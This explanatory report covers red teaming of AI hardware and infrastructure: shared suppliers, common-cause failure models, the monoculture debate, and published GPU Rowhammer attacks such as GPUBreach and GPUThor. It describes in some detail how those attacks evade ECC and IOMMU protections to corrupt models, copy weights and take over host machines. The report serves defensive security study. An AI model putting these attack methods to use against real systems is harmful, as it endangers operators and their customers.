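# Red teaming AI hardware and infrastructure to reduce systemic risk

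## What AI models run on, and what red teaming is

Red teaming is authorised testing in which a team pursues an adversary's goal against a system, the people who operate it, or the assumptions behind it. Companies that build AI models use it mostly on the models themselves, for example by trying to get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. But a model is a large file of numbers, and running it requires AI infrastructure: chips, the low-level software that controls them, networks, storage, power, cooling, and the companies that supply them. Many services share the same parts, so a single weakness can affect many of them at once. Whether red teaming can find such weaknesses and make a widespread failure less likely depends partly on how far the testing extends beyond the model into this infrastructure.

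### From a question to the power grid

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text travels over the internet to an AI gateway in a data centre. This software checks who is asking, filters the text and routes the request to a suitable server. There, serving software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs the model and sends back the reply one token at a time. If the gateway or the serving software crashes, users can't reach the model, even though it is intact. An intruder who controls either one can read the conversation or change the answer before it reaches the user, and no test of the model would reveal the intrusion.

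Serving software reaches the chip through a driver, which translates the software's requests into operations the chip can carry out. If the driver fails, the server can no longer use the chip. The software often runs in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs and separates it from other programs on the machine. This separation matters because data centres rent the same hardware to many customers, called tenants, whose work runs side by side. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes "breakout" attacks, in which a malicious tenant escapes a container and reaches the host machine or adjacent memory. A model on that machine is then no longer private, and the attacker may gain control of its weights, the numbers learned in training.

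A model's arithmetic runs on an accelerator, a chip built to do many calculations in parallel, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). High-bandwidth memory in the same package holds the weights and a running cache of the conversation so far. The accelerator often has to load both again for each new token, so the whole answer depends on that memory being correct. A defective accelerator can return a wrong result with no error message, which makes it harder to notice than one that has stopped working. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and Guo and Tomlinson trace some of it to faulty chips that slip through manufacturing tests. The model keeps answering, but some answers are wrong for reasons unrelated to its training. Memory can also expose private data. If the operator does not clear it properly between jobs, the next user may find remnants of the previous user's data.

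Firmware is the low-level software beneath the operating system that starts and controls each component. Servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely monitor temperatures, switch the server on and off, change its start-up settings and install new firmware. The BMC works independently of the main operating system, which helps administrators manage thousands of servers but also helps intruders. Malicious firmware can survive a fresh operating system and even a new disk, so a model's owner may wipe a server and reinstall everything while an intruder still controls the machine. If a BMC reports false temperatures, an operator may let the server overheat.

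The largest models do not fit on one chip. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand join the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as one computer. If a link fails, the chips on either side wait for data that does not arrive. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a weeks-long training run. Storage holds the saved weights, the training data, the checkpoints from which an interrupted run restarts, and often the documents a chatbot searches when answering. A corrupt weights file is worse in one respect than a faulty chip, because every server that loads it gets the same bad copy.

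All of this turns electricity into heat. Operational technology (OT), the control systems that run physical equipment, manages the power supply and the cooling. A false sensor reading or a malicious command can shut down a hall or let it overheat, which takes the model offline even if its software is sound. If the electricity grid outside the site fails, the model stays online only as long as the site's batteries and generators keep running.

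Every layer depends on suppliers. An attacker who tampers with a component before delivery, or with a widely used software package, doesn't need to break into the data centre. In December 2022, for example, attackers targeted PyTorch, a popular library for building models, through a malicious add-on named torchtriton. Guo and Tomlinson think the rush for AI hardware has made its supply chain more concentrated and easier to attack.

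They sort the computing part of the stack into four zones, which they adapt from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers:

- The access zone is where users, administrators and outside data come in. It normally holds the gateway.
- The computing zone holds the accelerators, their memory, the fast networks and the software that runs on them.
- The data storage zone holds datasets and saved models.
- The management zone holds the tools with which staff configure, monitor and log everything else.

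The zones help a tester trace attacks that cross from one zone to another. A BMC, for instance, sits on a server in the computing or storage zone, but administrators reach it from the management zone over a separate network. Someone who steals an administrator's password in one zone may therefore be able to switch off machines in another. The draft, which NIST released for comment in July 2026, leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort and does not cover the grid, so a tester who relied on it alone would miss them.

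### Red teaming and its neighbours

Several other kinds of test resemble red teaming, and people mix up the names. The management network, which connects a data centre's BMCs to its administrators, is a good example for showing how the tests differ.

A vulnerability scan sends automated probes to every BMC on that network and lists the ones with known flaws, such as out-of-date firmware. In a penetration test, a skilled person exploits a flaw from the list to see how much further they can get. They might move from one BMC to its server, and from that server to others. Guidance from CIS, the Center for Internet Security, distinguishes the two by whether flaws are exploited, and complains that people often use the terms interchangeably. According to the NIST control reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, penetration testers can target hardware and firmware as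 well as software. The testers and the owner agree on rules of engagement before the test begins.

A red team starts with a goal, such as copying a model's weights or switching off every server in a hall, and takes any route the rules allow. It could exploit a flaw in a BMC, or phone an administrator and talk them into giving away a password, which a scanner would not detect. NIST's guidance on these exercises, in the copy at myctrl.tools, covers email, telephone calls and shoulder surfing as well as attacks on hardware, software and firmware. The exercise also tests the defenders, so a team that takes over the BMCs without setting off an alarm has found a failure of detection as well as a way in. The *red team* entry in NIST's security glossary describes the team's job as improving an organisation's defences by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works against it. The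 *red team exercise* entry adds that the exercise should reflect real-world conditions.

CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an audit as an independent review. An auditor of the management network would check that a written policy keeps it separate from the office network, that the list of people with access is current, and that somebody reads the logs. The network can pass and still be easy to break into if the policy missed something. Audits also go out of date quickly, because traditional ones rely on what Guo and Tomlinson call "point-in-time snapshots" and AI systems change all the time.

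Random fault testing checks how a system handles faults that no adversary has chosen. For example, engineers unplug a switch on the management network, or garble a fraction of its messages, and watch whether the servers keep running. This is good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker will pick the most damaging fault and the worst time for it, and a random test may never try that combination.

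Red teaming can miss ways into a system, which matters for any claim that it reduces risk. The team needs only one way in, so it may succeed and leave several others unexplored. If it fails in the weeks available, that is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a war game of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the later history of the practice. The RAND Corporation ran Cold War simulations with a red Soviet side, the US National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to test their computer security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military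 and the CIA set up units to challenge the prevailing view. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to looking for flaws in individual generative models, usually after they have been built, whereas the older practice questioned whole plans, including whether to go ahead with them. They want red teams to also test the entire system, through seven stages from inception to retirement, and to examine how models, people and organisations affect one another. They support their argument with examples but don't count what red teams actually test. Their proposal is also somewhat narrow. They list hardware among the things red teaming should cover, but their seven stages follow the life of a software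 project and hardly address chips, firmware and cooling.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning for ordinary security flaws or exploiting them. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and borrow its rules of engagement, realistic models of the attacker and procedures for disclosing flaws. Their main reason is that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI, and parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

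Opponents of this view hold that AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate disclosure centres and separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. The difference is real, since many flaws in AI models have no known fix, whereas programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small change. For hardware, however, the difference shrinks. Sinha and colleagues give the counterexample of Spectre, a class of processor flaws that nobody can patch in general. The industry blocks particular attacks where it can and makes the rest harder. Red teams that test chips should expect some similar findings. A BMC is also an ordinary computer, whether or not the server it manages runs AI, so for infrastructure, at least, the case for a single discipline looks stronger.

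Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) count the infrastructure that hosts a model as part of the system, and warn that testers who ignore databases and other cloud resources will probably miss important weaknesses. NVIDIA puts security specialists and data scientists on one team, and its framework covers technical flaws at any level of the infrastructure. So the narrowing is not universal. Still, Microsoft's 100 products were models, copilots, plugins and other applications. NVIDIA's worked examples are problems such as development tools that run without a password, which are well below the model in the stack but still above the BMC.

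### Systemic risk, security and resilience

"Systemic risk" has two easily confused meanings in this field, and the older one comes from finance. The European Central Bank's *The Concept of Systemic Risk* (2009), written during the financial crisis, acknowledges that there was no agreed definition and distinguishes three forms. The first is contagion, where one bank's failure brings down another that had seemed solvent. The second is an outside shock, such as a recession, that hits many banks together. The third is an imbalance, such as a lending boom, that builds up over years and then unravels. All three have rough counterparts in a data centre. An intruder can move from one server to the next, a flaw in one firmware version can affect every machine that uses it at once, and operators can gradually come to depend on the same few parts because nothing goes wrong for a long time.

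The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* limits the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must involve large harm to the EU market or to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. A model that helped someone make a weapon could qualify even if nothing was wrong with the servers it ran on. A firmware flaw that disabled thousands of small, less capable models would not, though it might stop work in every office that relied on them. Some events would count under both meanings, such as the theft of a very capable model through a hardware flaw.

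Both meanings can appear in the same document. The European Systemic Risk Board's *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a formal warning from the body that monitors EU financial stability, is mostly about incidents that could spread quickly through banks via shared suppliers, shared technology and popular open-source components. It also refers to the AI Act's category of models "with systemic risk". The rest of this report uses "systemic risk" in the financial sense, meaning the risk that one failure or attack harms many dependent services at once, through a shared cause or by spreading.

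Security and resilience are also different. Security means stopping an attacker from getting in, or from doing harm once inside. Resilience, in the definitions that NIST collects, is the ability to keep essential functions going under stress or attack, even in a degraded state, and to recover in time to be of use. It covers accidents and natural events as well as attacks. On the management network, strong passwords and a separate cable are security measures, while a clean copy of the firmware and a second site that can take over the work are resilience measures. A red team tests security by trying to break in. If the system's owner lets it continue after it succeeds, it can also test resilience by observing what happens to the service.

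An operator can have security without resilience, or the reverse. A broken pump can shut down a heavily guarded site that has only one cooling loop. A chatbot that runs in five data centres will survive a fire in any one of them, but if all five use the same flawed firmware, an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest in the same way.

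## Why one hardware weakness can affect many AI services at once

The case for red teaming AI hardware generalises from examples like the five data centres with the same flawed firmware. It has five steps:

1. AI services depend on hardware, so they stop or go wrong when it does.
2. They share a small number of chip designs, suppliers and sites.
3. If a system and its backups share a flaw, adding more backups does not help.
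4. Adversarial testing can find such flaws before attackers do.
5. A single fix can then protect everyone who uses the flawed part.

Few people dispute that AI depends on hardware. Market figures support the claim about sharing, and the claim about backups is a standard result in reliability engineering. The claims about finding and fixing flaws are more open to doubt.

### How much AI services share

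In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon took 26% of the world's cloud infrastructure revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they took 61%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts the next largest companies, Oracle and SpaceX/xAI, at 4% and 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. These shares are a rough guide to AI capacity, since AI-specific services make up only about a third of the market. By counting chips instead, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

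Competing AI services can also run on hardware owned by the same company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power and runs mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Rival chatbots may therefore run in the same company's data centers.

AI services run on accelerators from several companies, however. Epoch AI found that Google had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself. A flaw in an Nvidia circuit would probably not affect TPUs. The supply chain is less varied further up. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the leading accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A defect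 in one company's memory could turn up in accelerators from rival companies.

Market share measures how much people depend on a company, not how much would fail together. Amazon runs many sites with several generations of hardware, so a flaw in one generation would not stop every site. Two small providers might share a weakness because they use identical BMC firmware, and market share figures would not show it. A red team needs to know which services run which version of which part.

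### Why backups fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared source. The nuclear industry did much of the early work on these failures because a reactor's safety depends on backups. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared source into a root cause, which is the underlying fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to it. The coupling factor can be a shared design, software, maintenance staff, set of procedures or location.

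The most widely used way to quantify shared failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part, and β is the fraction of λ that is shared.

Suppose that ten AI services each have a 1% chance of losing their computing power in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is one in a hundred billion billion. Now suppose that a tenth of each service's failures come from one shared cause, so that β is 0.1. With p for the 1%, the chance becomes approximately

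βp + ((1 − β)p)¹⁰ = 0.001 + 0.009¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

That is one in a thousand. The second term, for ten separate failures in the same year, is too small to matter.

Each service still has a 1% chance of failing each year, and the average number of failures among the ten is also unchanged. No one can therefore tell from a service's own reliability record whether its failures are independent of the other services' failures. The difference becomes visible only when several services fail together, which is too late to prevent that joint failure.

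A β of 0.1, or 10%, is on the high side. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the controllers in industrial safety systems, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. These values rest on expert judgement about industrial equipment, and some critics find the checklist's scores arbitrary. But large errors in β would not change the conclusion, because even 0.5% would give a one in 20,000 chance of losing all ten services, which is still far higher than 10⁻²⁰. The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every component, which is pessimistic for AI services because their settings and defences differ.

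The table shows what happens to the 0.1% when something about the ten services changes.

| Change | Chance that all the services fail in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.1% |
| Halve each service's independent failures | 0.1% |
| Add an eleventh service with the same shared cause | 0.1% |
| Remove half of the shared cause | 0.05% |

A red team can lower the shared term by finding a flaw in the common firmware, provided that someone then fixes it. It can't do much about shared causes that are not flaws, such as a storm that cuts power to a whole region. The fix also doesn't change the coupling, because all ten services still run the same firmware. The next flaw in it will again affect them all unless their owners separate or diversify the services. A red team can help with that if it discovers a coupling that nobody knew about. But it can't measure β, since finding a flaw does not show how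 often that flaw would bring services down.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, even on services that share nothing, because it comes from multiplying the probabilities of independent accidents, whereas the effort of attacking each service only adds up. In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, Cowan (2003) pointed out that someone who can break into one system can break into two different ones with roughly twice the effort. By the same reasoning, attacking ten entirely different services would take about ten times the effort of attacking one, and a government might be willing to do that.

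### Shared causes, cascades and lost suppliers

Many services can also fail together without a shared cause, through a cascade. In a cascade, several components share a load, and when one fails, the others have to carry more and become more likely to fail. Zio (2025) contrasts the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, a cascade, with the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a shared cause. In AI infrastructure, a firmware bug that stops every accelerator of one model on the same date would be a shared cause, while a broken cooling pump would start a cascade if the remaining pumps then wore out under the extra load.

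The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* excludes cascades from common-cause failure because analysts usually know which component feeds which and can include the cascade in their model of the plant. They use β for the remaining dependence, whose causes the model does not specify. This suggests another use for red teaming. When a team discovers that two supposedly separate systems rely on one management server, the owner can add that link to the model instead of accounting for it with a guess about β.

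Losing a single supplier would affect AI services gradually. If a fire closed a factory that made memory for several kinds of accelerator, every accelerator already in service would keep running, but over the following months operators would fail to get replacements and new capacity. A red team can trace the dependency, but only spare stock or a second supplier would reduce the harm.

Testers can find a shared flaw by examining one sample of a chip or a baseboard management controller (BMC) in a laboratory, because every identical copy has the same flaw. To study a cascade, in which one failure leads to others, they need the connected system or a faithful simulation of it, because a cascade depends on connections. Some attacks involve both a shared flaw and a cascade, as when a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) spreads because all the machines have the same flaw.

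### The monoculture debate

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. It compared the world's computers to a farm that grows a single crop, or monoculture. It argued that duplicate systems are a cheap defence against random faults, but that extra computers don't help if one attack can reach them all. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because their targets were so predictable. Geer and colleagues wanted society to use more than one kind of operating system. The trade association that published the paper had raised the same concern during the antitrust case against Microsoft, though it stated that they had reached their conclusions independently.

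Geer's *The Evolution of Security*, in ACM Queue, cites simulations at George Mason University in which the risk of a general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike. That figure is not a safe limit for accelerators, because an attacker may be unable to reach one accelerator from another. A column in Communications of the ACM pointed out that attackers prefer a monoculture because the results are more spectacular, whereas diseases find their victims at random. If so, sharing a design might raise the chance of an attack as well as the number of services it harms.

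The main objection to diversity was its cost. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith observed that airlines standardise their aircraft to save money, even though a design defect could ground the fleet. RedMonk (2003) added that a company with two operating systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to monitor, and asked how this made anyone safer.

Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later accepted much of this. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) notes that the Storm worm had affected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still differ in their networks, settings and updates. Schneier thought one system set up by experts was far more secure than two set up by less expert people. He also argued that two varieties are little better than one, and that a mixed network is as weak as its weakest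 part.

Using a second accelerator design can make model theft easier, but it can also keep some services running when one design fails. Suppose five of ten services use one design and five use another. A thief who wants a model stored on both needs a flaw in only one of them. But a flaw that disables one design leaves five services working, and users can switch to those services if they have spare capacity. An operator that wants to move its own model to the other design must also have prepared the software in advance because, as Guo and Tomlinson describe, Nvidia and AMD accelerators use different software platforms.

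The US Air Force faced a similar choice in 2007, when it planned to run nearly identical software on its desktop computers. It sponsored an expert workshop, and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported that uniformity protects against attacks on bad settings, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully, but makes attacks on flaws in the software itself worse. The workshop recommended going ahead, but with automatic changes to each copy, such as randomly arranging its memory, so that an attack written for one copy would usually fail on another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination "a very sensible defense".

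Rearranging programs in memory is less suited to AI hardware because it does not change the underlying circuits. The defence also often works by turning a break-in into a crash, which helps an operator keep its model's weights secret but leaves a hospital without the answer it needs. Uniform hardware makes testing cheaper, since one sample can represent thousands of machines, and makes a tested fix easier to distribute. For essential services, a few well-tested designs seem better than either one design or many.

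### Doubts about finding and fixing flaws

Testers may look in places that attackers ignore. The Air Force workshop warned that researchers without access to secret intelligence did not know which attacks were common and "might well be working on the wrong problems". It also considered a hostile government unlikely to use a subtle attack where an obvious one worked. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, also complain that AI red teaming concentrates on the model, and note that someone with access to the surrounding system can often do damage more easily there than by fooling the model mathematically.

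Hardware testers could mistakenly look for hardware flaws before basic security problems are fixed. Smith and Ingram's examples include malicious circuits hidden in chips and a laboratory attack that copied a model by reading unencrypted traffic to a GPU. The laboratory attack requires physical access to the machine. An operator whose administrators reuse passwords should fix that first. Still, workshop participants expected attackers to turn to flaws in the technology once insecure settings were fixed, which is a reason for well-defended operators to test their hardware before anyone attacks it.

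Some flaws, like Spectre, have no real fix because a manufacturer can update a chip's firmware but not its circuits. Guo and Tomlinson describe the hardware root of trust, the component that checks a machine's software before it runs, as "immutable". This prevents attackers from tampering with it but also prevents the owner from repairing it. If a red team finds a flaw there, or a physical weakness such as GPU Rowhammer, the operator may have to turn off a feature, stop renting the same chip to several tenants, or buy new chips. The finding is still useful, but the protection takes longer and costs more than the argument's last step implies.

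Disclosing a flaw in a shared part is risky too, because a warning to all its users also tells attackers that those users are vulnerable. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, and they expect AI to make attacks cheaper. Testers usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish once an update is ready, but this doesn't work for a flaw that can't be fixed. Testers also rarely know whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. If attackers would have, secrecy mostly leaves users unprepared, but if not, publication could cause the attack that the test was meant to prevent.

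Updates can themselves cause shared failures, since a faulty one can reach every machine as quickly as a good one. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and waiting to see whether they keep working. During that wait, the other machines still have the flaw that the update is meant to fix.

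## Laboratory attacks on GPU memory

In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses a few rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may hold another customer's data. Researchers have studied this in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, but first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card in 2025. Nvidia then advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory correct or detect a small number of flips. By August 2026, the research group behind the 2025 demonstration had also taken over a machine with ECC on.

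### How bits flip, and how ECC repairs them

DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware regularly recharges, or refreshes, every row. In GDDR6, the memory on the cards in these studies, it does so at least every 32 milliseconds. To access any bit, the hardware has to activate the whole row, which makes cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. One activation is harmless, but if a program activates the same row thousands of times before the next refresh, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to change the value of its bit. The checks that normally keep programs out of each other's memory don't prevent this, because the program accesses only its own data.

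Memory makers' main defence is target row refresh, in which the memory chip tracks which rows are activated unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also access decoy rows to push the rows that matter to the attack out of its records.

ECC lets bits flip and repairs them afterwards. Nvidia does not publish its method, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from their tests that the cards store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. The hardware calculates this byte from the data, so only some combinations of data and extra byte are valid. In this type of code, any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. The outcome then depends on how many bits flip in one block:

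- One flip leaves the block one bit away from the original and at least three bits away from any other valid combination. The hardware restores the original.
- Two flips leave it two bits away from the original and perhaps two bits away from several others. The hardware can't tell which is right, so it reports an error that it cannot correct.
- Three flips can leave it one bit away from a wrong combination. The hardware mistakes this for a single flip, "corrects" a fourth bit and passes on bad data as if the repair had worked.

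The last case, silent data corruption, requires three flips within 16 bytes, so ECC is a strong defence when flips are rare but weakens as they become more common.

### From a wrong answer to control of the machine

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They assumed that error correction (ECC) was off and that the attacker could run ordinary programs on a card shared with the victim. They found eight bit flips across four of the memory's banks (sections that the hardware can operate separately). The models they targeted stored weights as 16-bit numbers, and flipping the top bit of a number's exponent multiplies a small weight by 65,536. A single such flip in each of five image-recognition models cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, in the worst case from about 80% to under 1%.

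The Toronto team reported the attack to Nvidia in January 2025, and Nvidia published its first Rowhammer notice on 9 July, according to The Register as quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. Nvidia advised customers to enable ECC on cards where it is optional. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explained that ECC turns on automatically on Hopper and Blackwell cards that have it inside the memory chips. The advice fitted the evidence at the time, because each of the eight flips was alone in its row and ECC would have corrected it.

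But ECC takes up about 6% of the memory on these cards, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB, and slows some work by up to 10%. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The GPUThor team later rented three of its four test cards from a provider that did not let customers turn ECC on, so those customers could not follow Nvidia's advice.

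In spring 2026, three attacks named GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach went well beyond damaging a model by targeting the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in physical memory. If a bit flip changes an entry in the attacker's own page table, that entry can then point to another page table. The attacker can rewrite that second table to reach any part of the GPU's memory. Since a GPU can also read and write the memory of the host (the computer it is plugged into), the attacker may then be able to take over the whole machine.

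The three attacks differed in whether they could take over a host protected by an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting on many machines according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach worked with it on. The IOMMU lets the GPU access some memory that it has to share with Nvidia's driver, the program on the host that manages the card, and the driver treated the data there as valid. By corrupting that data, the attacker made the driver, which has full privileges, write to protected parts of the host's memory.

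GPUBreach also showed what an attacker can do with access to a GPU's whole memory, even without access to the host. Lin and colleagues stole another program's cryptographic keys and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one branch instruction in a mathematics library that many models use, which cut models' accuracy from as high as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so an operator who compared them with a clean copy would have found no difference.

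None of the three teams beat ECC in practice, and observers disagreed about how much protection it gave. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* told users that enabling it would mitigate the attack. Sims reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the GDDRHammer researchers, at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, thought ECC would only slow such attacks. Other researchers had already beaten this kind of ECC on ordinary server memory. The case for ECC on GPUs rested on how few bit flips anyone had managed to cause. *GPUThor* lists the flips per gigabyte on the A6000 as 16 for GPUHammer, 18 for GeForge, 45 for GPUBreach and 758 for GDDRHammer.

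### How GPUThor got past ECC

The earlier attacks split their accesses roughly evenly between decoy rows and the rows that cause bit flips. GPUThor identified two undocumented hardware behaviours, which concern how the GPU handles repeated requests and when the target row refresh defence acts. This made it possible to direct far more accesses at the rows that cause flips while still evading the defence. The rate of useful activations rose to 6.6 times that of GPUHammer, and the number of flips rose by a much larger factor.

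The team tested four cards with ECC off. The error counts are for 16-byte blocks, the size that ECC protects.

| Card | Flips per GB | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

The highest rate is not far below 550,000 per gigabyte, the rate for the best-known attack on ordinary computer memory. These results come from four banks per card, which is about half a gigabyte of the A6000's 48. An attacker with access to more of the memory would probably find many more double errors than the 387 in the table, and perhaps more triple errors.

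The 387 double and 2 triple errors occurred with ECC off, so they show only the kinds of errors ECC would have had to handle. CyberInsider (2026) presented them as errors that defeated ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* went further and reported a takeover of all four machines with ECC on. But the team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which it owned. In that test, the team caused 94 double errors, which ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple error, which ECC silently changed to a different wrong value.

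Lin and colleagues took over the host from this ECC-protected card in two ways. The first used the triple error, which the hardware reported as successfully repaired, so nothing crashed and the attacker could continue as in GPUBreach. This attack worked even with the IOMMU on.

The second route used double errors. ECC detects these, and the card responds by stopping every program on it, but that takes up to 10 milliseconds. Until then, the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table. It needed less than one millisecond to give itself administrator rights on the host, and those rights survived the crash. This route required the IOMMU to be off, and the team assumed that the attacker had already learned the location of a particular record in the host's memory. Usable errors were also easier to find for this route, since 26 of the 94 double errors fell in a useful place.

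In both attacks, the attacker was assumed to have sole use of the card, so giving each customer a separate card does not by itself protect the host. It does protect customers from one another's programs on the GPU.

ECC still made the attack much slower. With ECC off, the team completed the whole attack in about a minute on each of the four cards. With ECC on, it needed around four days to find suitable errors on the A6000, although the takeover itself then took under two minutes. Four days gives an operator time to notice. The cards count the errors they correct, and a sudden rise suggests an attack, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The cards also record when they retire a damaged row, but a silent triple error doesn't trigger that. Operators who turn on ECC but never check the counts lose much of the benefit.

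### The cost of repeated crashes

An attacker can stop a service without taking over anything. On the A6000, each double error killed every program on the card and left it unusable until a reset. Under constant attack, this happened about once an hour.

If a card works for a time W before each failure and takes a time R to recover, it is down for R / (W + R) of the time. A card that fails after each hour of work and needs 20 minutes to recover is down for 20 / (60 + 20), or a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues calculated 22.7%, or about five and a half hours a day, because they used a recovery time of 18 minutes from a study of cloud machines. They estimated that an A5000 would fail every 20 minutes, so with a 20-minute recovery it would be down half the time. Nobody has tested the A5000 estimate with ECC on. CyberInsider reported a reset every two hours on the A6000, which would mean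 14% downtime, but the team's count of 94 errors in about four days of attack supports the hourly figure.

The loss can extend beyond one card, since a job that runs on eight cards stops when one of them crashes. Each crash also erases any work the job has done since its last checkpoint. But the crash also stops the attacker's own program, which has to get back onto the card after every reset. An operator who compares crash times with customer records could identify the attacker fairly quickly.

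Some of the damage is permanent, because the card replaces a row with a spare after an error it can't correct, and each bank has only eight spares. The A6000 used up the spares in one bank within 18 hours and marked itself as defective, which qualifies it for replacement under Nvidia's warranty. The team pointed out that a dishonest owner could use this to get a new card for free. A malicious tenant could also wear out a rented card this way.

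### The cards that did not flip

The team also ran GPUThor on other cards that it could rent and found no bit flips. These cards included the A30, a server card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM); the RTX 4090, which has a later type of graphics memory called GDDR6X; and several GDDR6 cards from the newer Ada generation, such as the L4 and L40. For anyone who runs large models, these results matter at least as much as the successful attacks, because Nvidia's big server accelerators use HBM. All the takeovers so far have been on workstation-class or consumer cards.

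A card's generation and type of memory are evidently not enough to predict whether it is vulnerable. Lin and colleagues describe the vulnerable cards roughly as older ones with GDDR6, but their list of unaffected cards includes the A10, which has the same GPU design as the vulnerable A6000. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, noted in a security bulletin that the A10 also uses GDDR6.

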